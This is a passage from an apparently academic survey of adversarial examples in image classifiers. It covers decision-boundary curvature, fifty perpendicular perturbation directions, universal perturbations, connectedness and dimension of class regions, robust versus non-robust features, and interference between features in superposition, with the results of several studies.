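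The sign of the curvature depends on which side of the boundary the input is on. Paiton and colleagues define curvature as positive where the boundary curves around the input, like the inside of a bowl, and negative where it curves away, like the outside of a ball. If the boundary has curvature κ at the point nearest the input, then at a sideways distance s from that point it lies about |κ|s²/2 from its tangent plane, on the input's side if κ is positive and on the far side if κ is negative. When κ is positive, the radius of curvature at the nearest point can't be smaller than the margin, because a tighter curve would bring another part of the boundary closer to the input.

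In a ReLU network, the decision boundary's curvature is zero inside every facet and undefined at the edges. Paiton and colleagues therefore measured curvature in networks that used ELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that hardly changed the networks' accuracy. Other researchers have estimated how much the boundary bends from how the gradient changes over a short distance.

Early evidence suggested that the boundaries are flat. In their 2016 work on random noise, Fawzi and colleagues plotted slices of the input space through an image, spanned by the image's shortest adversarial perturbation and a random direction. The boundary looked almost straight except at corners where the regions of two other labels met. Even linear classifiers have such corners, so the curvature condition in the noise theorem applies only to boundaries between pairs of labels.

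A random direction can easily miss the directions in which a boundary bends. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, calculated all the principal curvatures at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, for two small networks. Most were close to zero, but a few were large. The boundary curved strongly in similar directions across images, and directions calculated from 100 training images were also ones in which it curved strongly near new images.

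They collected 200 of these shared directions, which make up 6.5% of the 3,072 dimensions. On average, a random vector has about 6% of its squared length in them, and the difference between two images has about 1%. Adversarial perturbations have about 41% in one network and 36% in the other. The shortest perturbation of an image meets the boundary at a right angle, so it can't be a direction in which the boundary curves at that point. The overlap means that directions in which the boundary curves near some images often lead across it near others.

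### Fifty perpendicular directions around an image

Paiton and colleagues asked how many separate directions reach the boundary within a short distance. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks labelled correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label while keeping every pixel value in range, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on. They stopped at 50 perturbations, which they found for every image.

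A linear classifier with ten labels would have at most nine such directions, if no pixel reached the limit of its range, because each region has at most nine flat walls and a step perpendicular to all nine weight vectors runs parallel to every wall. Finding 50 close crossings therefore suggests that the boundary bends around the image.

The distances grew slowly. The following table gives the number of images, out of 100, whose label changed within a given Euclidean distance along the first, second, fifth and tenth directions, calculated from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report for ResNet-50:

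| Training and distance | 1st | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 17 | 12 |
| Ordinary, 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| Ordinary, 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial, 0.5 | 28 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Adversarial, 1 | 60 | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| Adversarial, 2 | 97 | 94 | 85 | 81 |

In the ordinary network, moving a distance of 0.25 or less along the tenth direction still caused an error for 89 images. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of 0.25 alters each value by little more than one brightness step. The changes that caused errors became visible at around the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network, and only beyond the 50th for the ordinary one.

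Paiton and colleagues also tested the space between these directions. They drew 100 random mixtures of an image's first few directions, then of larger sets up to all 50, and searched for the boundary along each mixture. The average distance rose smoothly as they added directions, fastest at the start. In a few cases, the boundary between two close directions was much farther away.

These distances cover only the mixtures along which the boundary lay within the range of valid pixel values. Those were at least 40% of all mixtures for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. The boundary is therefore close along many mixtures of the 50 directions, but not all.

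The curvature measurements covered 50 images, with ten directions per image. Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvature. In the ordinary network, the mean curvature near images tended to be negative, so on average the boundary curved away from the image. Curvature was much stronger within the directions the search had found than within random ones, which helps explain why random slices look flat. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and more distant, especially near the images, but less so in random directions.

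In their 2017 study, Fawzi and colleagues also found a bias towards negative curvature. However, if the image's own label comes first in their printed formula, a negative value means that the boundary curves around the image, the opposite of Paiton and colleagues' convention. The two results may therefore conflict about which way the average boundary bends. Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier formulas were inaccurate, and checked their own on simple surfaces with known curvature. One earlier formula is meant to remove the part of a vector that lies along the gradient, but does so correctly only if the gradient has length 1.

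Adversarial training also made the mix of wrong labels near an image more varied for eight of the ten classes in ResNet-50 and for six in WideResNet-70, a larger network. Otherwise, the two designs gave similar results, and the training method affected distance and curvature far more than the design did.

All these distances are upper bounds, so a better search could only strengthen the finding that boundaries are close. The comparison between training methods is less certain, because the search may come nearer to the true minimum on one network than on another. Distance is also an imperfect measure of how different an altered image looks to a person. One ship altered by 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, while a horse altered by 1.2 was still clearly a horse.

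The networks are also small by 2026 standards. ResNet-50 has roughly 25 million parameters, while the largest certified network described earlier has two billion. CIFAR-10 images are tiny too. On MNIST, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images, so the count of 50 does not hold even for all small datasets.

### Are the errors in isolated pockets?

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely find. Random sampling does rarely find them, but that doesn't require pockets. Because of the √n gap described earlier, random steps also rarely cross a large, flat boundary close to the image.

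The perpendicular directions provide a more specific test of whether the errors near an image form a single round pocket. For 50 mutually perpendicular lines from the image all to hit such a pocket, the pocket's radius would have to be at least 98 times the margin (the distance from the image to the pocket).

Random mixtures of the 50 directions often reached the boundary at similar distances. For one image, the average distance along mixtures of all 50 was only 0.093. Fifty small pockets, one in each direction, could also produce 50 crossings, but a random mixture would usually miss them all. Paiton and colleagues conclude that their results contradict both isolated pockets and the idea that sharp spikes in the boundary cause adversarial examples. Small pockets may still exist elsewhere, but they aren't needed to explain why errors are so close to these images.

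### One perturbation for many images

If the boundaries near different images share directions, a single perturbation might carry many images across. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images. Their program starts with a perturbation of zero and goes through the images one by one. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change an image's label, DeepFool finds the smallest addition that would, and the program adds it. If the total exceeds a size limit, the program reduces it to fit.

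They then added the finished perturbation to 50,000 new images, with a limit of 10 brightness steps per value. The table gives the share of images whose label changed, first with a perturbation made for the network itself and then with the one made for VGG-19:

| Network | Its own perturbation | VGG-19's perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 57.2% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 64.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.5% |
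| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 53.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 58.0% |

A single perturbation built from just 500 training images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, changed GoogLeNet's labels on more than 30% of new images. After VGG-F was trained further on altered images, a newly built perturbation still had a success rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7% before that training.

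Universal perturbations are larger than those made for one image. In another test, a universal perturbation with a Euclidean length of at most 2,000 brightness units, about 4% of the length of an average image, changed 85.6% of CaffeNet's labels. DeepFool's perturbations for single images averaged 0.27% of the image's length, so the universal perturbation was about 15 times as long. A random perturbation would typically have to be nearly 400 times as long as the margin to change a label.

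In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues first tried to explain universal perturbations by assuming flat boundaries. If the shortest perturbations that move each image across a boundary all lie in a space of only m dimensions, then adding or subtracting some vector in that space will move most images across their boundaries. The length of that vector is proportional to √m times the margin. For a linear classifier with L labels, m is at most L − 1, because each boundary's weight vector is the difference between two labels' weight vectors. In deep networks, m was usually larger than the number of labels, and the predicted lengths were too long to explain the results.

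A step parallel to a flat boundary never reaches it, but a boundary with positive curvature bends around the image, so a sideways step eventually crosses it. If the radius of the curve is 50 margins, a sideways step of about 10 margins in either direction is enough. When many images share such a direction, one perturbation can change all their labels. The researchers found shared directions of positive curvature in deep networks, and random vectors drawn from them worked well as universal perturbations. This is compatible with the negative mean curvature that Paiton and colleagues measured, because an average over thousands of directions can be negative even if the boundary curves strongly around the image in a few.

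### Whether decision regions are connected

A region is connected if a continuous path inside it joins any two of its points. In 2017, Fawzi and colleagues looked for such paths in CaffeNet's regions. Their program first tries the straight line between two inputs with the same label. If the line leaves the region, the program moves the line's midpoint to a nearby point with that label, then repeats the process between the new point and each input.

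The tests covered 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds: two ordinary photographs, an ordinary photograph and an altered photograph of something else, and an ordinary photograph and altered random noise. The alterations gave the second input the same label as the first. The program found a path between the two inputs every time. As far as these tests show, an adversarial example labelled "puma" is therefore in the same region as ordinary photographs that get that label, rather than in a separate one.

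The regions that deep networks assign to each class are not convex. About 80% of straight lines between two photographs in the same region stayed inside it, but mixtures of five or more photographs usually fell outside. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 89% of the straight lines between correctly labelled ships stayed in the ship region, and that paths made of several lines connected all the ships. *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks* (2023) also found connecting paths in every case it examined.

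*Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves that networks whose layers are no wider than the input and narrow towards the output generally produce only connected decision regions. For deep networks, the proof requires an activation function whose output can be any real number, which excludes ReLU. Many image networks also have a first layer far wider than the input, so the theorem doesn't explain the measured paths.

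A connected region can still have a hole through it, like a ring. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested for holes by joining four images with the same label into a loop and trying to stretch a surface across the loop without leaving the region. Their program checks labels on a grid, splits any patch that fails into four, and moves wrongly labelled points back into the region. It accepts a patch without further checks once its corners have the right label and differ by no more than about half a brightness step per value.

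The program filled all 6,000 loops tested in six ImageNet classifiers, including two transformers. It also filled all 2,000 loops in trained CIFAR-100 networks. In networks with random weights, whose scores the researchers had adjusted so that the networks predicted a variety of labels, it filled only 877 of 1,520. A failure doesn't prove a hole exists, since the program may have run out of steps. In an artificial region with a known hole, it correctly failed to fill the loop when the hole's radius was at least half a brightness step, but it missed holes with a radius of a quarter of a step or less.

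That resolution is coarse compared with adversarial perturbations. DeepFool's average perturbation for GoogLeNet corresponds to roughly a quarter of a brightness step per value, so the test could miss gaps of that size. When Swaminathan and Akgün checked two of the finished surfaces more closely, 6 of 8,450 points had the wrong label, all inside patches the program had accepted for being small.

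## How much of the input space each class occupies

A connected decision region can be a thin thread through the input space or fill a large part of it. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples exist because these regions extend in so many dimensions. Under this hypothesis, the inputs that a network confidently labels "cat" spread out in almost every dimension of the input space, far more than photographs of cats do, so every image is close to one of these inputs. Training affects how far a network's regions extend, but not the dimension of the input space, which is the starting point of the theorems about unavoidable errors.

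### Sampling a perceptual manifold

Most classifiers convert their scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a label as the set of all inputs that the network gives that label with a probability above 90%. The perceptual manifold for "dog" includes many photographs of dogs and any noise that the network labels "dog" with a probability that high.

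Their program finds a point in this set by starting from random noise, with each value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It then changes the image in small steps that raise the probability of the chosen label, moving any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest limit. It stops when the probability passes 90%. The researchers estimated the dimension in two ways, using up to a million such samples per label.

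The participation ratio is a soft count of the directions in which the samples vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the perpendicular directions of greatest variation, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Three equal variances give a participation ratio of 3, and a single nonzero variance gives 1. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 2, because one direction has most of the variance. Rescaling the whole set of samples doesn't change the ratio, so a solid ball in the CIFAR-10 input space has a participation ratio of 3,072 even if its radius is a thousandth of a brightness step.

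The other estimate uses each sample's two nearest neighbours. On a surface of dimension d, the ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's exceeds μ for a fraction μ^(−d) of the samples. Half of the samples therefore have a ratio above 1.41 when d is 2, 1.035 when d is 20 and 1.0014 when d is 500. The measured ratios give an estimate of d, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with d. With too few samples, the estimate is too low, so the figures for networks are lower bounds.

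### Nearly every dimension

The table compares the samples with photographs of the same classes:

| Network | Input dimensions | Participation ratio, network | Participation ratio, photographs | Nearest-neighbour estimate, network | Nearest-neighbour estimate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
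| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | – | – |

CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, converts an image and a text into vectors and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them. Salvatore and colleagues counted an image as part of a caption's perceptual manifold if this cosine was at least 0.6. Photographs typically reach only about 0.3 for a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", and white noise reaches 0.25. The threshold therefore excludes typical photographs, but the search still found noise-like images that met it. The manifold for a caption of random letters had the same dimension as those for meaningful captions.

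These results show that networks confidently label images that people would see as noise. But the participation ratios are close to what the starting noise alone would give. As Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, a limited number of samples lowers the measured ratio. If every coordinate is available, their approximation reduces to

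1/measured ratio ≈ 1/number of samples + 1/true ratio.

A million images of pure noise would therefore score about 3,063 in 3,072 dimensions and about 130,800 in 150,528. The ordinary networks' samples score almost the same. Most of the variances Salvatore and colleagues measured for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are also around 0.1, close to the noise's variance of 1/12 in every direction. The search apparently reaches 90% confidence with changes so small that the samples keep nearly all of the noise's spread.

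The searches show that, for an ordinary network, a typical noise image is close to images the network confidently assigns to each label. But the participation ratio of 3,060 mostly reflects where the searches began. If they began from photographs, small changes would again be enough, and the samples would have nearly the same participation ratio as the photographs. The measured ratio for the same perceptual manifold could therefore be about 3,060 or only a few dozen.

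The photographs also represent only part of what people can recognise, which includes many images that no camera would produce. Benchmarks rely on the assumption that changing every value by up to 8/255 preserves the true label. If so, the images that a person would call a cat include a small cube around each cat photograph, extending in all 3,072 dimensions. Such small changes affect the participation ratio much less than they affect the number of dimensions. Suppose the values in a class of photographs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the class has a ratio of 10. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps, raises the ratio only to about 13. Leaving out slightly noisy photographs therefore doesn't fully explain the gap between 10 and 3,060.

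### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can predict the distance to a set from its dimension alone. To connect the two, they model a perceptual manifold as a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in an input space with D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²,

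where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid and the second term is zero if R is larger than √(d/6).

The formula follows from the squared difference between two random points, here the image and the ellipsoid's centre, which averages 1/6 per direction. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d of the directions, so the whole difference remains there. In the other d directions, the centre is about √(d/6) away, and the ellipsoid covers R of that distance.

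The next table applies the formula to balls, whose radii are all equal, in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images:

| Radius | Squared distance to a 20-dimensional ball | Squared distance to a 3,072-dimensional ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 509 | 468 |
| 10 | 509 | 159 |
| 20 | 509 | 7 |

In this model, a class region with low dimension must be far from most images, but one with high dimension is not necessarily close to them. For example, a small ball is far from most images even if it has the same dimension as the input space.

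In their own simulation, Salvatore and colleagues chose radii between 6 and 30 to match their estimated volume of an ordinary network's perceptual manifold. The squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The formula gives only 11 at full dimension because it treats the ellipsoid as a ball. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, compared with 22.6 between two random images. But the usual CIFAR-10 limit allows a Euclidean change of at most 1.74, and much smaller changes make ordinary networks misclassify images. The model explains why a perceptual manifold might be closer than another random image, but its distances are far too large to explain adversarial examples.

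A flat boundary separates dimension from distance completely. Suppose a linear classifier with equal weights is confident on one side of a hyperplane. The search moves each noise image along the weight vector until it reaches the hyperplane. The samples then vary equally in the 3,071 directions parallel to the hyperplane and not at all along the weight vector. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the participation ratio is about 3,071 at every distance:

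| Distance of the hyperplane from the centre of the input space | Participation ratio | Share of all images on the confident side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,071 | about 3 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 3,071 | about 2 in a trillion |
| 5 | 3,071 | less than 1 in 10^60 |

The middle row also shows that a region can be close to nearly every point in the input space while filling very little of it. The confident side contains almost none of the possible images, yet a typical noise image is only about 2 away from it.

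Every non-empty perceptual manifold has full dimension in the ordinary sense. Because the probabilities vary continuously, an image classified with more than 90% confidence is surrounded by a small ball of such images, except for any part of the ball outside the range of valid pixel values. The same is true for a robust network, which has to be correct throughout the full-dimensional tube that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe around the data. So training can make a region narrower in many directions, but a robust region can't literally have only 20 dimensions.

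### Measuring volume directly

Salvatore and colleagues argue that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so a network must confidently give each label to exponentially many images that a person would not. But a region's volume depends on its widths as well as its number of dimensions. A 3,072-dimensional cube with sides of length 0.5 fills only about 1 in 10^925 of the input space. The perceptual manifolds of a network's ten labels can't overlap, since two labels can't both have a probability above 90%, so on average each fills at most a tenth of the input space.

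Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, estimated volume directly rather than inferring it from dimension. For networks that tell handwritten 0s from 1s, they estimated how many of all possible images produce each score. Random sampling would almost never find an image with a rare score, so they adapted a method from physics. Their program keeps a running estimate of how common each score is and steers towards the rare ones, using gradients to choose which pixels to change. On a toy problem small enough to check every input, its estimates matched the exact counts.

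In both networks tested, most possible images were unrecognisable and got strongly negative scores, so the networks confidently gave them the same label. Among inputs with the same scores as real digits, unrecognisable images also heavily outnumbered digits. This supports the claim that networks confidently label vast numbers of meaningless images. But one label's region had far more volume than the other's, although both have the same dimension.

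### Eighteen networks compared

If the hypothesis is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds that lie farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on one ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 17 robust ones from RobustBench. Both estimates of dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. For the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250 and the nearest-neighbour estimate about 150, still well above the figures for photographs. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

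The relationship is far from proportional, and labels within one network differ widely:

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratios |
|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 on average |
| 43.21% | 1,397 for "dog" to 3,016 for "frog" |
| 60.04% | 307 for "dog", 289 for "horse" |
| 71.07% | 140 for "horse", 133 for "dog", 80 for "deer" |

The second network correctly labels 43% of attacked images, but its "frog" manifold scores almost as high as that of a network with no robust accuracy. The last two rows list only the labels for which the search turned noise into a recognisable animal. For most other labels, even the robust networks' samples looked like noise.

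The 90% threshold complicates the comparison. Ordinary networks often give their correct predictions more than 95% confidence, while robust networks typically give theirs only 60% to 70%. A robust network's perceptual manifold therefore leaves out many images that the network labels correctly, and the search has to go further to reach it. A network's confidence can also change without its decision boundary changing. With two labels, 90% confidence requires a score difference of about 2.2. If the difference grows by 1 per unit of distance, the perceptual manifold begins 2.2 units beyond the boundary. Multiplying all scores by ten reduces that distance to 0.22, but the predictions and margins stay the same. Setting the threshold relative to each network's usual confidence would reduce this problem. Differences in confidence probably aren't the whole explanation, since rescaling the scores would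 not by itself turn noise into a recognisable horse.

The second prediction also held. The squared distance from the starting noise to the sample was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds and fell towards zero for the highest. However, dimension and distance were measured from the same searches, so some correlation between them is likely whatever the shape of the region. When a search ends after a tiny change, its samples keep the spread of the noise, which gives a high participation ratio. A longer search can add strong patterns that many samples share, which lowers the ratio. If it adds variation in just ten directions, with the same total variance as the noise, the ratio falls from 3,072 to about 40, although the samples still vary as much as before in all the other directions.

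The distances are upper bounds, and the longest ones may be loose. Under the earlier assumption about pixel values, a typical photograph has a squared distance of about 450 from random noise. If the network gives such a photograph more than 90% confidence, a search that ends at 600 has missed a closer point of the perceptual manifold.

Distances to the "truck" manifold were slightly shorter when starting from photographs of other classes than from noise, and the two distances were strongly correlated across networks. This makes the noise results more relevant to real images, but the hypothesis also implies that every label should be close to each photograph. Paiton and colleagues used entropy to measure the variety of wrong labels along their 50 perpendicular directions. It averaged 1.52 over the ten classes for the ordinary network and 1.70 for the adversarially trained one. If these entropies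 use natural logarithms, they correspond to about 4.6 and 5.5 equally common wrong labels, out of a possible nine. The nearest boundaries therefore lead to some labels more often than others, and the imbalance is greater in the ordinary network. The remaining labels may still be only slightly farther away.

### An earlier study with the opposite trend

Fort and Ganguli, who also worked on the 2026 paper, had earlier estimated the dimension of each class's region in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022). For each target label, they started from a training image with a different label and searched for the target within a random flat slice of d dimensions. They took the region's dimension to be 3,072 − d, using the smallest d at which the search typically reached 50% probability for the target label. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, every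 label's region had an estimated dimension above 3,000, so fewer than 72 random directions were enough to reach any label.

This method also depends on how close the regions are. By the formula for random subspaces, a search over 72 directions reaches a flat boundary at about 6.5 times the margin, which is still a short distance because an ordinary network's margins are so small.

Across many training settings and network designs, networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and to 15 kinds of image corruption. This is the opposite of the 2026 trend for adversarial attacks. Larger training sets and wider networks also raised the dimension. Training on randomly shuffled labels lowered it, although a network trained this way learns nothing useful about new images. Averaging the predictions of several networks improved accuracy but lowered the dimension. The two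 studies used different measures and tested different kinds of robustness, so both results can be correct. But a low dimension isn't a reliable sign of a good classifier, and the 2026 correlation may not hold for networks that become robust in other ways.

None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to lower the dimension of its perceptual manifolds. Adversarial training directly pushes the boundary away from images, which could lower the measured dimension as a side effect. Salvatore and colleagues suggest looking for training methods that reduce the dimension itself. If such a method worked without adversarial examples and without simply lowering the network's confidence, attacking the resulting network would test whether a lower dimension improves robustness.

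## Why training leaves the boundary close to the data

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the correct labels. The loss depends on the scores at the training images, not at points nearby. Training will therefore use patterns that help predict the label, even ones that a tiny change to the image can reverse.

### Many weak clues

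*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple problem in which accuracy and robustness conflict. The two labels, +1 and −1, are equally common. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise, and many weak features. Each weak feature is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly on the label's side of zero.

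Suppose there are 3,072 weak features, each with a mean of 0.054 towards the right label. Together they form the two round clouds described earlier, so the sign of their average gives the right label 99.87% of the time, although each feature alone is hardly better than a guess. If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.108 towards the wrong label, which is only about a ninth of its standard deviation, each mean becomes −0.054 and the accuracy falls to 0.13%.

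A typical input is 0.054 from this classifier's boundary by the max-norm distance formula, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses only the strong feature. The strong-feature classifier is right 95% of the time, and shifts smaller than 1 don't change its accuracy.

No classifier can be both very accurate on unaltered inputs and robust to this shift. After the shift, the weak features look exactly as they would for the other label. An attacked input whose strong feature is right therefore looks like an unaltered input with the other label whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that relies on the weak features gets the unaltered input right and the attacked one wrong, and one that relies on the strong feature does the reverse. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, because the strong feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, robust accuracy is at most 19 times the error rate on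 unaltered inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 99.87% has at most 2.6%. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the data distribution.

In this model, the safer classifier is five points less accurate, but maximising accuracy reduces robustness even when the gain in accuracy is much smaller. Suppose the strong feature instead follows a bell curve with a mean of 3 towards the right label and a standard deviation of 1, which makes it 99.87% accurate on its own. The most accurate classifier weights every feature in proportion to its mean. Including the weak features cuts the error rate from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 90,000, or about 13 fewer errors on a test set of 10,000. It also cuts the max-norm distance from a typical input to the boundary from 3 to 0.11.

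Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in linear classifiers of MNIST digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave those pixels none. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when they kept only the well-correlated pixels. As they added the weakly correlated pixels back, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

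### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues gave this distinction a general definition. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to each input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, which means it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed every input, within the permitted limit, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A useful, non-robust feature has a positive average before the attack but not after it.

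In the weak-feature model, the strong feature's usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and shifting the feature by 0.108 lowers this to 0.79. The average of the weak features, rescaled to variance 1, has a higher usefulness of 0.95, but shifting each weak feature by the same amount lowers it to −0.95. Nothing in ordinary training favors the strong feature. Whether a feature counts as robust also depends on which perturbations people choose to allow in the definition.

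The definitions also connect to the tilted boundaries described earlier. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two Gaussian classes with opposite means and the same spread. If the directions vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance, so it relies heavily on directions in which the data vary little. For example, suppose the class means are ±1 in one direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and ±0.03 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The weights are then 1 and 300, and the classifier is 99.92% accurate, but its boundary is only 0.033 from the class means. A classifier using only the first direction would be 84% accurate, and its boundary would be 1 from the class means.

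Tanay and Griffin attributed such tilts to overfitting. In this example, though, the tilt is steep because the thin direction predicts the label, and it would remain with unlimited data. According to Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training in this model has the same effect as adding variance in every direction, and larger permitted perturbations add more. At one setting of their formula, the weights become about 1 and 2.7, the distance grows to 0.37, and accuracy falls to 86%.

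### Learning from the wrong labels

The relabelling experiment mentioned earlier, in which Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on adversarially altered images with the wrong labels, was a test of whether real images contain useful non-robust features. Only such features should predict the new labels. The table gives the networks' accuracy on ordinary images with correct labels:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
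|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In the random version, the visible content of the original picture is unrelated to the new label. A perturbation might add a little visible content of the new class, but Ilyas and colleagues cite a check by Goh which found that this adds only a small amount of accuracy. The last row is a harder test. If every cat is labeled "dog", a network that learned what cats look like would call every cat in the test set a dog. The networks were still right on 43.7% of the images, so they must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in ordinary pictures.

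In a second experiment, the researchers removed non-robust features instead. They changed an unrelated image until it produced the same response in the last inner layer of an adversarially trained network as a chosen training image did, then gave it the training image's label. Ordinary training on a full set of such images produced a network with good clean accuracy and substantial robustness. When they used an ordinary network to make the images, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The training data can therefore determine how robust a network becomes, even if the training method stays the same. However, making the robust data required an adversarially trained network.

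Not every adversarial example contains such features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a counterexample by Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network cannot learn to classify ordinary images. They conclude that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples but may not be the only one. The relabelling experiment also has another explanation. Under the dimpled manifold model, the second network reconstructs the position of the first network's boundary. But that boundary classified ordinary images accurately, so the two explanations are partly compatible.

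### Why one perturbation fools several networks

Shared features would explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. In the weak-feature model, the attack moves every weak feature towards the wrong label. Its direction depends on the data, not the classifier, so it works on any classifier that relies on those features, including one trained on a separate sample.

Suppose two networks have flat boundaries equally far from an input, and their weight vectors differ by an angle θ. The shortest perturbation that reaches the first boundary covers only a fraction cos θ of the distance to the second, so it must be 1/cos θ times as long to fool both networks. In the 2013 experiment with two halves of MNIST, lengthening the perturbations by two thirds made them fool the second network far more often. For flat, equally distant boundaries, that much extra length is enough if the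 angle is below 53°. Two random directions in 784 dimensions are typically about 88° apart, so the two networks' boundaries must be closer to parallel than random ones near many of the images.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the explanation with five network designs. They trained each on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ordinary images. They then compared that accuracy with how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of the same design. Designs that learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool. Nakkiran's examples fit this pattern, because they don't transfer between networks and a new network learns nothing useful from them. But five designs are a small sample, and a design similar to the ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for other reasons.

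### Interference between stored features

Recent work looks for the cause inside the network. The inner layers of a network seem to represent many features as directions, and there can be more features than dimensions. The directions then cannot all be perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. To read feature j, the network takes the dot product of the layer's activity with that feature's direction vⱼ. The result is

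aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ),

where aⱼ is the feature's own strength and the sum, called interference, comes from all the other features. Few features are active in an ordinary image, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, in combinations that ordinary images never produce, until their interference outweighs the true signal.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small artificial networks. Each class had its own input values, and the correct label was the class whose values had the largest total. An inner layer compressed the input into fewer dimensions than there were classes before the network computed its scores. The arrangement of the class directions determined the best attack, and the perturbations found by projected gradient descent had a cosine similarity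 of 0.92 to 0.97 with that attack. When the inner layer instead had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the prediction also altered the true label.

Results from the same networks suggest another explanation for why attacks transfer. When the input features varied independently, networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlations between features made the arrangements more similar. Correlating the features in pairs raised the transfer rate to 33%, and a stronger pattern of correlations across all of them raised it to 98%.

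The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the scores. For each attack, they predicted from the class directions how the scores of the classes not involved in the attack would move, and compared this with the effect of the perturbation. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect prediction:

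| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Clean accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

The prediction works best in networks whose inner representations have too few dimensions to classify well. In networks without a narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 under the weakest penalty on large weights. Stronger penalties reduced the inner representation from about 29 effective dimensions to 6 and raised the correlation to 0.79. The correlation measures only which other scores move during an attack, so it does not show that interference brings the boundary closer to the image.

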